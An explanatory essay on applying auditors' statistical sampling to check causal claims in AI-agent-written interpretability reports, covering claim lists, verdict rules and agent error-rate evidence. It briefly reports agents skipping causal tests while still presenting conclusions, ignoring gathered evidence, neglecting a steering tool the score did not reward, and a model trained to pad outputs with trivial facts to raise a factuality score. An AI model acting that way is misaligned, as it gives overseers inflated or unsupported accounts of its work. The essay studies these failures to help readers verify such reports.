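# Statistical spot-checking of causal claims in long interpretability reports

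## What is an agent-written mechanism report, and why check only some of its claims?

A mechanism report explains how parts of a neural network produce a behaviour, such as how a language model finds the capital of a state or keeps track of what someone believes. A model's millions or billions of numbers are set by training rather than by a programmer, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out afterwards what those numbers do. People used to write the reports, but AI agents, which are language models that can run code and act on the results, now write them too. One agent-written report can contain hundreds of causal claims, which are statements that changing a named part of the network would change its behaviour in a stated way.

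Anyone with access to the network can re-test one such claim with a new experiment, but re-testing hundreds is much harder. Auditors and survey statisticians have long dealt with lists too long to check in full. Their methods can help readers of these reports work out how many randomly chosen claims they must re-test to put an upper limit on the share that is false.

### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

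Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers with two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with large collections of artificial neurons. Many mechanism reports stay at this level and describe what a given head or MLP layer does.

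A single neuron is a poor unit of explanation because it typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network that re-expresses the neurons' activity in units called features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained theirs so that only about a hundred features are active at each token. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas.

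A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that produces one behaviour. An attribution graph maps this kind of structure for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens and the candidate next tokens, and each edge has a number showing how strongly one node directly increases or decreases another's value. Even after researchers remove the weak nodes and edges, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They make it readable by grouping features with similar meanings and roles into supernodes.

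In the standard example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku received the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and answered Austin. The graph shows both steps that a person would take. Features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and these, along with features for the idea of a capital, feed features that promote the word Austin.

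But the graph describes an approximation of the model, in which researchers have replaced the MLP neurons with features. The best replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. They add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but the two networks may still produce them in different ways. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, and they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

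### Interventions

Testing whether the network itself works as the graph suggests requires changing something inside it. Most such tests use one of three interventions.

Ablation switches off part of a model, usually by setting that part's output to zero. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing one attention head in the small model Pythia-1B cut the model's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.34 on questions about what another person believes, but barely changed its general ability to predict text.

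*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) defines activation patching as replacing a component's output on one prompt with the same component's output on another. For example, a model might complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If a certain head supplies that name, patching in its output from a sentence about Sarah and Michael should make the model less likely to answer "Mary".

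Steering turns features up or down while the model runs. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated California features instead, the model answered Sacramento.

An intervention tests a claim only if the result could have contradicted the claim. Lindsey and colleagues' method holds the earlier layers at fixed values, so some of the effects on features in those layers match the graph by construction. They therefore put most trust in effects on the model's output.

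### How agents write the reports

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli et al., 2026) describes a typical working loop. Its agent, HyVE, starts from a circuit that someone has already located and examines the components one at a time. It runs code to record where a component attends and when it is active, then proposes a short hypothesis about the component's role. Next, it writes a plan for an intervention, including which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it, and runs the intervention. If the hypothesis is refuted, the agent adds it to its notes and forms a new one. Once every component has an explanation, the agent writes a summary of the circuit.

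The number of experiments grows quickly. Haklay and colleagues ran a similar agent on six circuit-analysis tasks from earlier research, and it made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component analysis.

Mechanist, a system by Wang and colleagues, also chooses what to investigate. One agent proposes hypotheses using a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms, a second runs experiments using a library of 32 methods, and a third checks whether the results hold up with other data, methods or models. A fourth sends weak results back for revision. The cycle stops when the conclusions seem reliable or the revision budget runs out. A reader would want to know which of these ended it.

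Agents do not always use the tests they have. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent that explains single features for $0.39 to $1.70 each. They gave it a steering tool so that it could discover what a feature causes, but it rarely used the tool because the automatic score for its explanations did not reward causal findings.

A second line of work cheaply automates the labelling of attribution graphs. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that the graph for one short factual prompt on the small model Gemma-2-2B has 600 to 5,000 features. An experienced person takes about two hours to read one by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a small language model, GPT-5 mini, to label the graphs instead. The model first describes each feature, using five texts that activate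 it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, sorts the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges or drops groups. Labelling a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05, and a denser one of about 585 features costs about $0.60.

This procedure found a supernode for the intermediate step (Texas, in the Dallas question) in 97 of 100 similar questions. Steering supported the labels, since suppressing the supernode made the right answer less likely and doubling its activity made it more likely. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. Patel and colleagues then labelled 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia text. At five cents per graph, the labelling costs about $50, while full annotation by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours at the rate they quote.

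Other pipelines group the features differently. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes which input tokens drive each neuron and which output tokens it promotes, clusters neurons with similar profiles, and has a language model describe each cluster. A second model then predicts the profile from the description alone, and a closer prediction gives the description a higher score. Birardi and Paulo record how each feature responds to a few related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and group the features by applying fixed rules to the responses. The rules placed 458 of the 1,182 features in a Dallas graph into eight supernodes. To test the labels, they suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for Texas, and checked whether the answer became Austin. It did for 40 of 49 states, and for none when they swapped random features instead.

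Eight supernodes form 28 pairs, and each arrow between two of them in a report is a causal claim about the network. Across a few dozen prompts, an agent easily produces hundreds of these claims.

### Why reading is not checking

Even a careful reading of a report is a poor substitute for running its experiments. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator and compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 30 pieces of interpretability research, some by agents and some by people. When the evaluator could run the code, it agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time. Versions that saw only the written report, or saw the code but could not run it, agreed about 45% of the time. The checks were yes-or-no, so guessing at random would agree half the time. These versions tended to fail work too often.

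Running an agent's code can reveal errors in its report. One report gave 0.66 as the measure of how well the agent's circuit matched the full model, but a rerun gave 0.72. The agent had computed its figure on only part of the examples. This error understated the match, so it was not an attempt to flatter the result.

A researcher may not have time to re-test every claim. Suppose each re-test takes an hour, including setting up the intervention, choosing fresh prompts and deciding the verdict. The hour is an assumption, but not an excessive one, since the human experts in that comparison needed 2.2 hours on average for each piece of research. At an hour each, 300 claims would take seven and a half weeks of full-time work, and the agent may have produced another report by then.

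A second agent can re-test every claim, with no need for a sample, when each test takes a minute of computing time and a simple rule settles the verdict. For harder claims, a second agent helps less, because people would have to check its verdicts too. The stronger agents that Khan and colleagues studied usually formed sensible hypotheses but were weakest at testing them, with incomplete test plans, code that failed or questions they left unresolved.

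### A first sample from an invented report

The calculations below use an invented report with 300 causal claims, numbered in a list so that a checker can sample them. The claims come in 30 groups of ten. Claims in a group share a script, a set of prompts or a feature label, so one mistake can make all ten false. Ten headline claims carry the main conclusions and are weighted 40 points each. The other 290 share 600 points equally, or about two points each. The simplest calculation ignores both the groups and the weights.

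The error rate is the share of the 300 claims that are false, under a rule for verdicts that the checker fixes beforehand. Suppose the checker uses a random number generator to pick 14 claims, re-tests them, and finds all 14 true. The report may still contain false claims. If 60 were false, an error rate of 20%, the first claim drawn would be true with probability 240/300, the second with probability 239/299, and so on to 227/287 for the fourteenth. The product of these fractions is 0.041, so a report with 60 false claims would pass the check about one time in 25, and one with more false claims would pass less often.

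The checker can therefore put the error rate below 20%, with less than a 5% risk of being wrong. This 20% is an upper bound, meaning a figure that the true error rate exceeds only with a stated small risk, usually 5%, over repeated random samples. The 95% confidence applies to the procedure, so if many checkers drew their own samples and reasoned this way, at most one in twenty would be misled. It doesn't mean that this particular report has a 95% chance of being sound, and 14 clean re-tests don't show that all 300 claims are true.

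The probability of a clean sample barely depends on the length of the list. With 30,000 claims, 6,000 of them false, it would be 0.044 instead of 0.041. Sampling is therefore attractive for very long reports, because the number of claims a reader has to check depends on how low a bound they want and hardly at all on how much the agent wrote.

The claims to check must be drawn at random. Patel and colleagues read ten of their 1,000 Wikipedia graphs by hand, chosen by having a language model rate how interesting the graphs were. That was a sensible way to find something worth studying, which was their aim, but those ten graphs can't be used to estimate how many of the other 990 have wrong labels.

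### The auditor's ledger

Auditors have worked with this problem for most of a century. They can examine every item, examine particular items, or sample, according to the *Thematic review* of audit sampling by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator. The American standard, *AS 2315* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), justifies sampling by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm of a wrong conclusion. If that comparison does not favour sampling, the auditor must examine everything.

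The auditor first decides how much misstatement the account could contain without misleading anyone, then examines every entry too large to leave to chance. The auditor samples the rest in a way that gives each entry a chance of being selected, checks each sampled entry against the evidence for it, and uses the errors to estimate the total error in that group. If a sample of 50 entries out of 1,000 is overstated by $3,000 in total, the estimated overstatement for all 1,000 is $60,000. The auditor adds any errors found in the large entries and compares the total with the limit set at the start, leaving a margin because a different sample of 50 could have given a different figure.

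Auditors had particular trouble with samples that contained no errors, and people who check mechanism reports can expect the same. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes 55 audits of customers' debts that researchers had picked because they contained many errors. Even in these, the median share of entries in error was only 2.4%. At that rate, a sample of 100 entries would contain two or three errors on average, and sometimes none. The usual textbook formula estimates uncertainty from the spread of the errors in the sample, so when there are no errors it absurdly gives an uncertainty of zero. In 1963 Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, presented a method that gives a usable upper bound on the error even then. Auditors care mostly about the upper bound because the danger lies in accepting a balance that is further off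 than they think, just as readers of a mechanism report risk accepting one with more errors than they think.

The parts of the two problems correspond as follows.

| Auditing a ledger | Checking a mechanism report |
|---|---|
| Ledger entry | Causal claim |
| Recorded amount | Effect that the claim states |
| Correct amount, from the audit | Result of the re-test |
| Misstatement | False claim |
| Materiality | Tolerable error rate |

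An error in financial accounts is material if it would probably change the judgement of a reasonable person who relied on them. The equivalent threshold here is the tolerable error rate, the highest error rate at which the reader would still use the report. A reader who wants ideas for the next experiment might accept 20%, but one who plans to switch off a safety test because of the report should not.

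The comparison is loosest at the top of the table. Each ledger entry already has its own line and dollar amount, and the amounts add up to the balance. A mechanism report is largely prose, so someone has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. For example, "the state features determine the answer on all fifty capital questions" could count as one claim or as fifty. Someone also has to judge how much each claim matters, which is how a headline claim in the example report gets its 40 points. Two careful checkers could divide and weigh the same report differently and get different error rates from identical experiments.

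A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no case of anyone drawing an audit sample from a mechanism report. The closest example is a medical paper, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which describes a software pipeline that accepted as correct 14,274 claims about the treatment of heart disease. Experts then reviewed 100 of these blind and found five wrong. Eleven of the 100 came from a small set on which an automatic judge had disagreed, so the errors had to be weighted to estimate the rate among all accepted claims. The weighted estimate was 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 wrong claims. The experts could judge each claim against the cardiologists' guidelines, but someone checking a claim about a mechanism has no such text and must decide before the experiment what result would make the claim false.

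## What counts as one claim, and when is it false?

Before drawing a sample, a checker needs a claim list, which numbers every causal claim in the mechanism report, and a verdict rule, which specifies the experimental result that would make each claim false. Both involve choices that can change the error rate.

### From a paragraph to a list

Suppose the example report contains this paragraph about how a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city:

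> Head H carries the identity of the state from the city's name to the end of the question. With H switched off, the model no longer names the right capital. Replacing H's output with its output on a question about another state is enough to make the model name that state's capital. H acts through the MLP in layer 20. The circuit works this way for all fifty states.

The paragraph contains at least five claims, and each needs a different re-test.

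| Kind of claim | What would be true of the network | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | H carries the state, rather than the city | Patching in H's output from another city in the same state changes the answer |
| Necessity | The model needs H to answer correctly | Accuracy holds up with H switched off |
| Sufficiency | Changing H's output alone changes the answer | The answer stays the same after patching from another state |
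| Connection | H's effect passes through the layer-20 MLP | Patching H still changes the answer while that MLP's output stays fixed |
| Scope | The circuit works for every state | It fails for at least one state |

The claim that head H carries the state can be true while the claim that the model needs H is false. This happens if H carries the state when the model runs without intervention, but a second head takes over whenever H is off.

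Another checker could reasonably count each state as a separate claim, making 54 claims instead of five. Suppose the first four claims are true but the circuit fails for four states. The short list then has one false claim in five, an error rate of 20%, and the long list has four in 54, or 7%. A reader who tolerates an error rate of up to 10% would reject the paragraph based on the short list but accept it based on the long one. The long list can also give the higher error rate. If the circuit failed for 15 states and the first four claims still held on most prompts, the short list would again give 20%, but the long one would give 28%.

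The short list suits a spot check better, because a random sample of 14 claims from the long list would contain about 13 about single states and only one about how the circuit works. A workable rule is to split a sentence wherever two parts need different experiments, and nowhere else. The re-test of a scope claim can then cover many states at once.

### What happens when researchers split text into facts

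In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write biographies and split them into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. People then checked each fact against Wikipedia, and the score was the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict per sentence would often have hidden which facts were supported. Facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the start. If agents' reports follow the same pattern, a checker who starts on page one and stops when time runs out will underestimate the error rate.

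Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold well enough for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but the first two fail for claims about mechanisms, because people can dispute what a result means and a headline claim matters far more than a detail.

The score also depends on the method used to split the text into claims. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied six splitting methods to biographies from twelve language models. The average biography yielded from 20.0 to 42.3 valid sub-claims, depending on the method, and the same biographies received different factuality scores. They judge a split by whether it covers everything in the sentence, adds nothing to it, and fully separates the parts. A claim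 list must meet the first two standards. The third is harder to define because researchers have never agreed on what makes a claim atomic, as *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) acknowledges.

Splitting claims more finely doesn't always give better verdicts. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy as a fact-checker but multiplied the cost by two to four. In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting raised an automatic checker's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on claims that already held a single fact, but by 25.8 points on scientific claims, which often contain two or three facts. Claims about circuits look more like the scientific ones. A part can also lose its meaning on its own, and *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests rechecking each part alongside the whole claim as a remedy.

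If the checker leaves bundles intact, the verdict rule has to cover claims that are partly right. *CREDENCE* treats a scientific claim as refuted if any part of it is refuted. This can raise the error rate considerably. Suppose each of the 300 claims in the example report had three parts, and 45 of the 900 parts (5%) were false. If the false parts came three to a claim, 15 claims would be false, and the error rate would still be 5%. If each fell in a different claim, 45 claims would be false, and the error rate would be 15%.

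### Duplicates, trivial claims and claims that are not causal

Repeated and obvious claims bias the count in the report's favour. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Mistral 7B to write biographies full of obvious statements, and its factuality score rose from 54% to 83%. Training it to repeat easy facts gave 78%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82% with obvious statements. An agent could pad a mechanism report the same way, intentionally or not.

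The filter keeps only claims that don't follow from one another, and it gives little or no weight to statements that are true of almost any subject, such as that a person exists. With the filter, the 83% fell to 36%, the 78% to 22%, and GPT-2's 82% to less than 1%. Mistral's ordinary biographies lost only about four points.

The first half of the filter also applies to a claim list. If the truth of one claim guarantees the truth of another, the checker keeps only the stronger one. "The model needs H for all fifty states" guarantees "the model needs H for Texas", so the checker removes the Texas claim, even if it appears in a different chapter. But if the stronger claim is false, the report gets no credit for the weaker one, which may still be true. Claims that only share a script or a set of prompts should stay separate because, although they may fail together, one can also be true while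 another is false.

The checker should also remove sentences that aren't causal claims. "H is most active on the city's name" describes a correlation, "we used 200 prompts" describes the method, and "the circuit is surprisingly simple" is an opinion. For sentences that mix fact and opinion, the splitting instructions in *TriQua* (2026) are to keep only the fact, so "The innovative Company X released Product Y" becomes "Company X released Product Y". Claims about effects that the experimental method guarantees should be removed too, since no result could contradict them.

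It can be unclear whether a sentence makes a causal claim. "H encodes the state" might mean only that a researcher can read the state off H's activity, or that the model uses H to find the answer. If later conclusions depend on the second meaning, the sentence belongs on the list. The checker should keep the removed sentences in a separate file so that others can object, and should finish the list before drawing the sample. Otherwise the checker may be tempted to merge or remove a claim that has just failed.

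### Fixing the verdict rule before the experiment

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found both explanations partly right, but the studies' methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues also point out that the result of a patching experiment can depend on the prompt used for the patch and on how the researcher measures the effect. Scoring the model's answers by probability instead of by the raw scores behind the probabilities can change which components look most important. A checker who makes these choices after seeing the results can often get whichever verdict they expected.

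The rule therefore has to specify the prompts, the intervention, the baseline and the size of effect that counts. For the claim that the model no longer names the right capital when H is switched off, the rule might read as follows.

- **Prompts:** 200 capital questions that the agent didn't use and that the unmodified model answers correctly.
- **Intervention:** replace H's output with its average output over those questions. Setting the output to zero could give later layers a value they never normally receive, and the model might fail for that reason alone.
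- **Baseline:** do the same to 20 other heads chosen at random, in case almost any damage lowers accuracy.
- **Effect size:** the claim is true if accuracy falls below 20% without H but stays above 80% for at least 19 of the other heads. Otherwise it is false.

The effect size matters most because researchers rarely state it in their claims. In the earlier example, Wang and colleagues switched off an attention head, and the model's accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 0.86 to 0.34. This result confirms a claim that accuracy falls by at least half and refutes a claim that it falls below 0.2. If an agent had written only that the model "relies on" this head, the checker would have to choose between these readings. A claim that a model "no longer names the right capital" calls for a strict threshold, while a claim that a component "contributes to the answer" would be true even if accuracy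 fell only a few points, and is hard to refute.

With a fixed rule, two people who run the same experiment should reach the same verdict. That verdict can still be wrong, because 200 fresh questions can give a misleading result by chance.

### False, overstated, unsupported or untestable

Claims can go wrong in several ways that a single label doesn't distinguish. Min and colleagues examined why their annotators had marked 30 statements from a search-based system as unsupported. For 13, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the statement. Seven more failed only when the annotators read the whole page, often because it didn't mention something it should have mentioned if the statement were true. Five were subjective, the annotators had marked three by mistake, one was irrelevant, and one conflicted with a Wikipedia page that was itself inconsistent.

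For a claim about a mechanism, four labels cover most cases.

A claim is false if the re-test gives the opposite of what the claim predicts, for example if the model answers just as well without H. It is overstated if only a weaker version is true, for example if the circuit works for only 46 of the 50 states. An overstated claim is false as written, and the simplest rule is to count it as a full error, but the checker can instead count it as a fraction of one.

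A claim is unsupported if the experiments in the report don't establish it. For example, the agent may have seen that H is active on city names and concluded that the model needs H, without switching H off. The claim may still be true. If the re-test confirms it, it counts as true, but the checker should note the missing evidence because it reveals something about how the agent works. A careful experiment can also support a claim that then fails on fresh prompts.

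A claim is untestable if no feasible experiment could count against it, as with "H plays a part in the model's sense of geography". The checker should record untestable claims separately from re-tests that failed to run, for example because the code crashed or the model didn't fit on the available hardware. In those cases the fault may lie with the checker, and another attempt may settle the claim.

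Whether a report passes can depend on how untestable claims are counted. Suppose 15 of the 300 claims in the example report are false and 30 are untestable. Leaving out the untestable ones gives 15 false claims in 270, or 5.6%. Counting them as false gives 45 in 300, or 15%. If the tolerable error rate is 10%, the report passes only when the untestable claims are left out.

Auditors meet the same problem when the paperwork for a sampled entry is missing. Under the PCAOB standard, they should consider whether counting the missing items as misstated would change their conclusion. If it would, they should look for another way to check the items and consider whether the reason the paperwork is missing makes the people who kept the records less trustworthy. Otherwise, they don't need to check the items. When auditors test whether a company followed its own procedures, they ordinarily count an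 item they can't examine as a failure.

A checker can also count untestable claims as false by default. This also stops an agent from lowering its measured error rate by wording its shakiest claims too vaguely to test. But it penalizes an agent that understands the network and writes loosely, so it helps to report the error rate both with and without the untestable claims.

### What an intervention can establish

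Suppose the checker patches H, the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, and the verdict under the rule is "true". The experiment shows that changing H's output can change the answer. The paragraph also includes the claim that H carries the state when nobody interferes, which doesn't follow without identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports one causal explanation over its rivals.

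*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three conditions for activation patching. The components under test must account for all the routes by which the model produces the behaviour, the patch must not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit, and the measure of success must capture the behaviour the claim is about. Claims about features need further conditions, including that the learned features match the model's own units rather than being only one of many ways to divide up its activity.

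These assumptions do fail. Lin and Liu recount how Makelov and colleagues changed a model's activity along what seemed to be the right direction for a feature and got the expected change in behaviour, but changing it along an unrelated direction had the same effect. Leask and colleagues trained two feature dictionaries of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in the larger one were missing from the smaller, so it's hard to argue that either dictionary contains the model's true parts.

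Lin and Liu then audited ten interpretability papers to see whether researchers state such assumptions. None had a section on them, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a success score, such as how much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces, as proof of the causal claim, and three more did so in part. The other two, which kept the score separate from the assumptions, were both critiques of existing methods.

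The audit supports only a modest conclusion because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, and one person coded them. A paper can also state its assumptions without a dedicated section, which is why the six partial discussions matter. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. Lin and Liu stress that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, but an abstract can't show whether the body of the paper has one. They counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a success score as proof, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

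Repeating the agent's intervention on new prompts during a spot check tests the effect but not the assumptions. The checker can either word the claim as an effect ("patching H changes the answer") and accept a narrower conclusion, or add a control that would expose a bad assumption, such as patching in an unrelated change of the same size. The effect may be enough for a reader who only wants to steer the model, but a reader who wants to know what the model will do on unfamiliar prompts needs to know the mechanism.

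### How far raters agree about what a claim asserts

The largest attempt to grade interpretability claims one by one shows how much the grade depends on how a claim is read. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026; a different paper from Lin and Liu's) compares the strength of the wording with the strength of the evidence for 186 claims from 50 papers. It uses a three-rung scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is for associations, with words such as "predicts". The middle rung is for the effects of interventions, with words such as "mediates". The highest is for counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on the same input if something inside the model had been different, and the paper places "encodes" and "the circuit" there. A claim overreaches if its wording is on a higher rung than its evidence.

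The raters were language models. In the main ratings, made under human oversight, Claude Opus 4.5 judged that 53.5% of the claims overreached, or 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count against a paper. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then rated every claim from identical instructions. The share rated as overreaching ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across models, or about 64 to 122 claims. Claude Opus 4.5's share this time was 41.9%.

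In 47.8% of cases, all seven model raters agreed on whether the claim overreached. Their kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The main figure varied more with the choice of rater than with the choice of papers. Its 95% interval, which accounts for chance in which papers were sampled, runs from about 44% to 63%, and the seven raters' figures span a wider range.

Joshi and colleagues rightly warn that their figures don't show that the findings are wrong, since an overreaching sentence can describe a solid result. In the terms used above, these claims are overstated or unsupported as worded, which leaves open whether a re-test would confirm them. The study is still useful to anyone writing a verdict rule, because most of the disagreement among its seven models was about how to read the sentence. All seven agreed on what the evidence could establish for 70%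 of claims, but on how much the wording asserted for only 34%.

Joshi and colleagues themselves classify "encodes" inconsistently. Their instructions to raters put it on the highest rung, but their checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only an association.

A re-test with a numerical threshold should leave less room for disagreement than a rating of prose, but someone still has to decide what experiment would test "H encodes the state". It would be sensible for two people to separately write rules for judging the same twenty or so claims, and to compare them before running any experiments. If their rules often differ, even a precise error rate will mean little.

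### What the report leaves out

A sample from the claim list can only test what the agent wrote. Suppose a second head does the same job as H and the agent never looked at it, or the agent found that the circuit fails on questions in Spanish and didn't mention it. All 300 claims could pass, and the reader would still be misled. Min and colleagues' score has the same limitation. It measures the share of stated facts that are right, so a model can raise it by writing less.

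Auditors test separately whether the recorded entries are real (existence) and whether any entries are missing from the records (completeness). As the PCAOB standard explains, auditors can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones, so they must sample from a source that would contain the omissions. For example, they can look for unrecorded purchases in the payments a company made afterwards, and for unrecorded sales in its shipping documents.

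The network is one such source for a mechanism report. A checker can pick heads at random from those the report doesn't mention, switch each one off and run the capital questions again. A large fall in accuracy reveals a part the report left out, although testing one head at a time will miss pairs of heads that can cover for each other. The checker can also draw new prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, including prompts in other languages, and see whether the circuit accounts for the answers.

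The agent's log of experiments is another source, and the one most like the shipping documents. The checker can draw experiments from it at random and see whether the report includes the results that went against its conclusions. But the log covers only what the agent tried, so a head it never examined will be missing from the log as well as the report.

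## How often have agents' claims about mechanisms turned out wrong?

To plan a spot check, a checker has to guess the error rate. If a fifth of the claims are false, re-testing a handful will usually reveal at least one error. If only one in fifty is false, re-testing a handful will usually reveal none, so the checker needs to set aside time for a much larger sample.

We have no random sample of re-tested claims from a mechanism report, so we have to guess the error rate from related measurements. These count different things, such as components, numbers or whole papers, and the rate depends heavily on which is counted. In one set of papers by agents, 20% of the individual checks failed but 84% of the papers did.

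### Circuits with known answers

The most direct evidence comes from small networks whose workings researchers know in advance. Khan and colleagues tested their agent HyVE on AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark they built from 84 such networks. Each network does a simple job, such as sorting a list or working out what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For each job, a compiler turned a short program into a transformer. The developers of an earlier benchmark then trained a more natural-looking network so that its parts would do the same jobs as the transformer's. The program therefore shows what each part should do, and Khan and colleagues used it to label 163 components (120 MLP layers and 43 attention components).

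HyVE had to give each component one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for a layer that detects the letter x, and a short description of what the component does in the task. Two language models marked each description as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0), and Khan and colleagues kept the lower mark. HyVE also had to work out what the whole network does. Its results depended on which language model it used.

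| Model | Correct role tags | Description score | Correct overall task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Between 21% and 33% of the role tags were wrong, even though tags are easy to guess. The correct tag is "mapper" for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always answered "mapper" would get 44% right without running an experiment.

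The descriptions are closer to what a mechanism report contains, but their scores don't translate directly into an error rate. Gemini's 0.59 could mean that 59% of its descriptions were right and the rest wrong, or that 18% were right and the rest partly right. If a partly right description counts as false, as an overstated claim does under the simplest verdict rule, Gemini's error rate is between 41% and 82%. The scores are also deliberately strict, because each description gets the lower of two marks, but they agreed well with the marks that people gave to 68 of the descriptions (a kappa of 0.76).

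In Khan and colleagues' ratings, the agents were weaker at testing hypotheses than at forming them. On a scale from 0 to 2, a subset of the three stronger models' hypotheses averaged 1.94 for how well they followed from the agent's observations. The plans for testing them scored 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. One agent claimed that a layer recognises spam by combining information from earlier words, when the layer actually detects each spam keyword separately. The agent planned to test its claim by interfering with the layer and seeing whether spam detection got worse, which could show that the layer matters for spam detection but not that it combines information.

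An agent's own tests are therefore weaker evidence than they may look in a report. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the description scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. HyVE stops after three attempts at a component and keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation. If a report doesn't mark these explanations as tentative, readers will take them for findings.

HyVE at least has a fixed testing stage. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without prescribing how it should organise the work. It ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it guessed the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network. It still identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same language model, so someone who looked only at those answers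 would not have noticed the missing experiments.

Agents skip tests in other sciences too. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs on problems such as identifying molecules and working out electrical circuits. In 53% of the records analysed, the agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it, and in 68% it gathered evidence and then ignored it. The models were older (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), and a language model labelled the records. The 53% counts records with at least one untested hypothesis, so it doesn't measure the share of hypotheses that were untested or false.

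### A circuit in an ordinary language model

The benchmark networks are tiny, averaging about two labelled components each, and they do program-like tasks. To test a more realistic case, Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers, which other researchers had found in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. They used their own interventions to establish the roles of the circuit's ten components. Three people then rated the agents' descriptions by majority vote.

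| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

If partly right claims count as false, the error rates are 20%, 40% and 90%. Gemini wrote by far the worst descriptions here, though it had written the best ones for the small networks. It often saw that a component's activity correlated with the answer and concluded that the component helped produce it.

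Khan and colleagues had deliberately kept components that look important but make little difference when changed, so these ten may be harder than the average component. Even if they were a random sample from a much larger circuit, two errors in ten would be compatible with a true error rate from 3% to 56%. The case does show that an agent's record on one kind of network is a poor guide to its record on another, so it makes sense to sample each report separately.

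### Why agreement with published work can mislead

A convenient way to estimate the error rate is to give agents circuits that people have already explained and compare the answers. Haklay and colleagues did this for six published analyses, with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. A second model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's explanations and matched it to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 chose the description that the original researchers gave for the same component.

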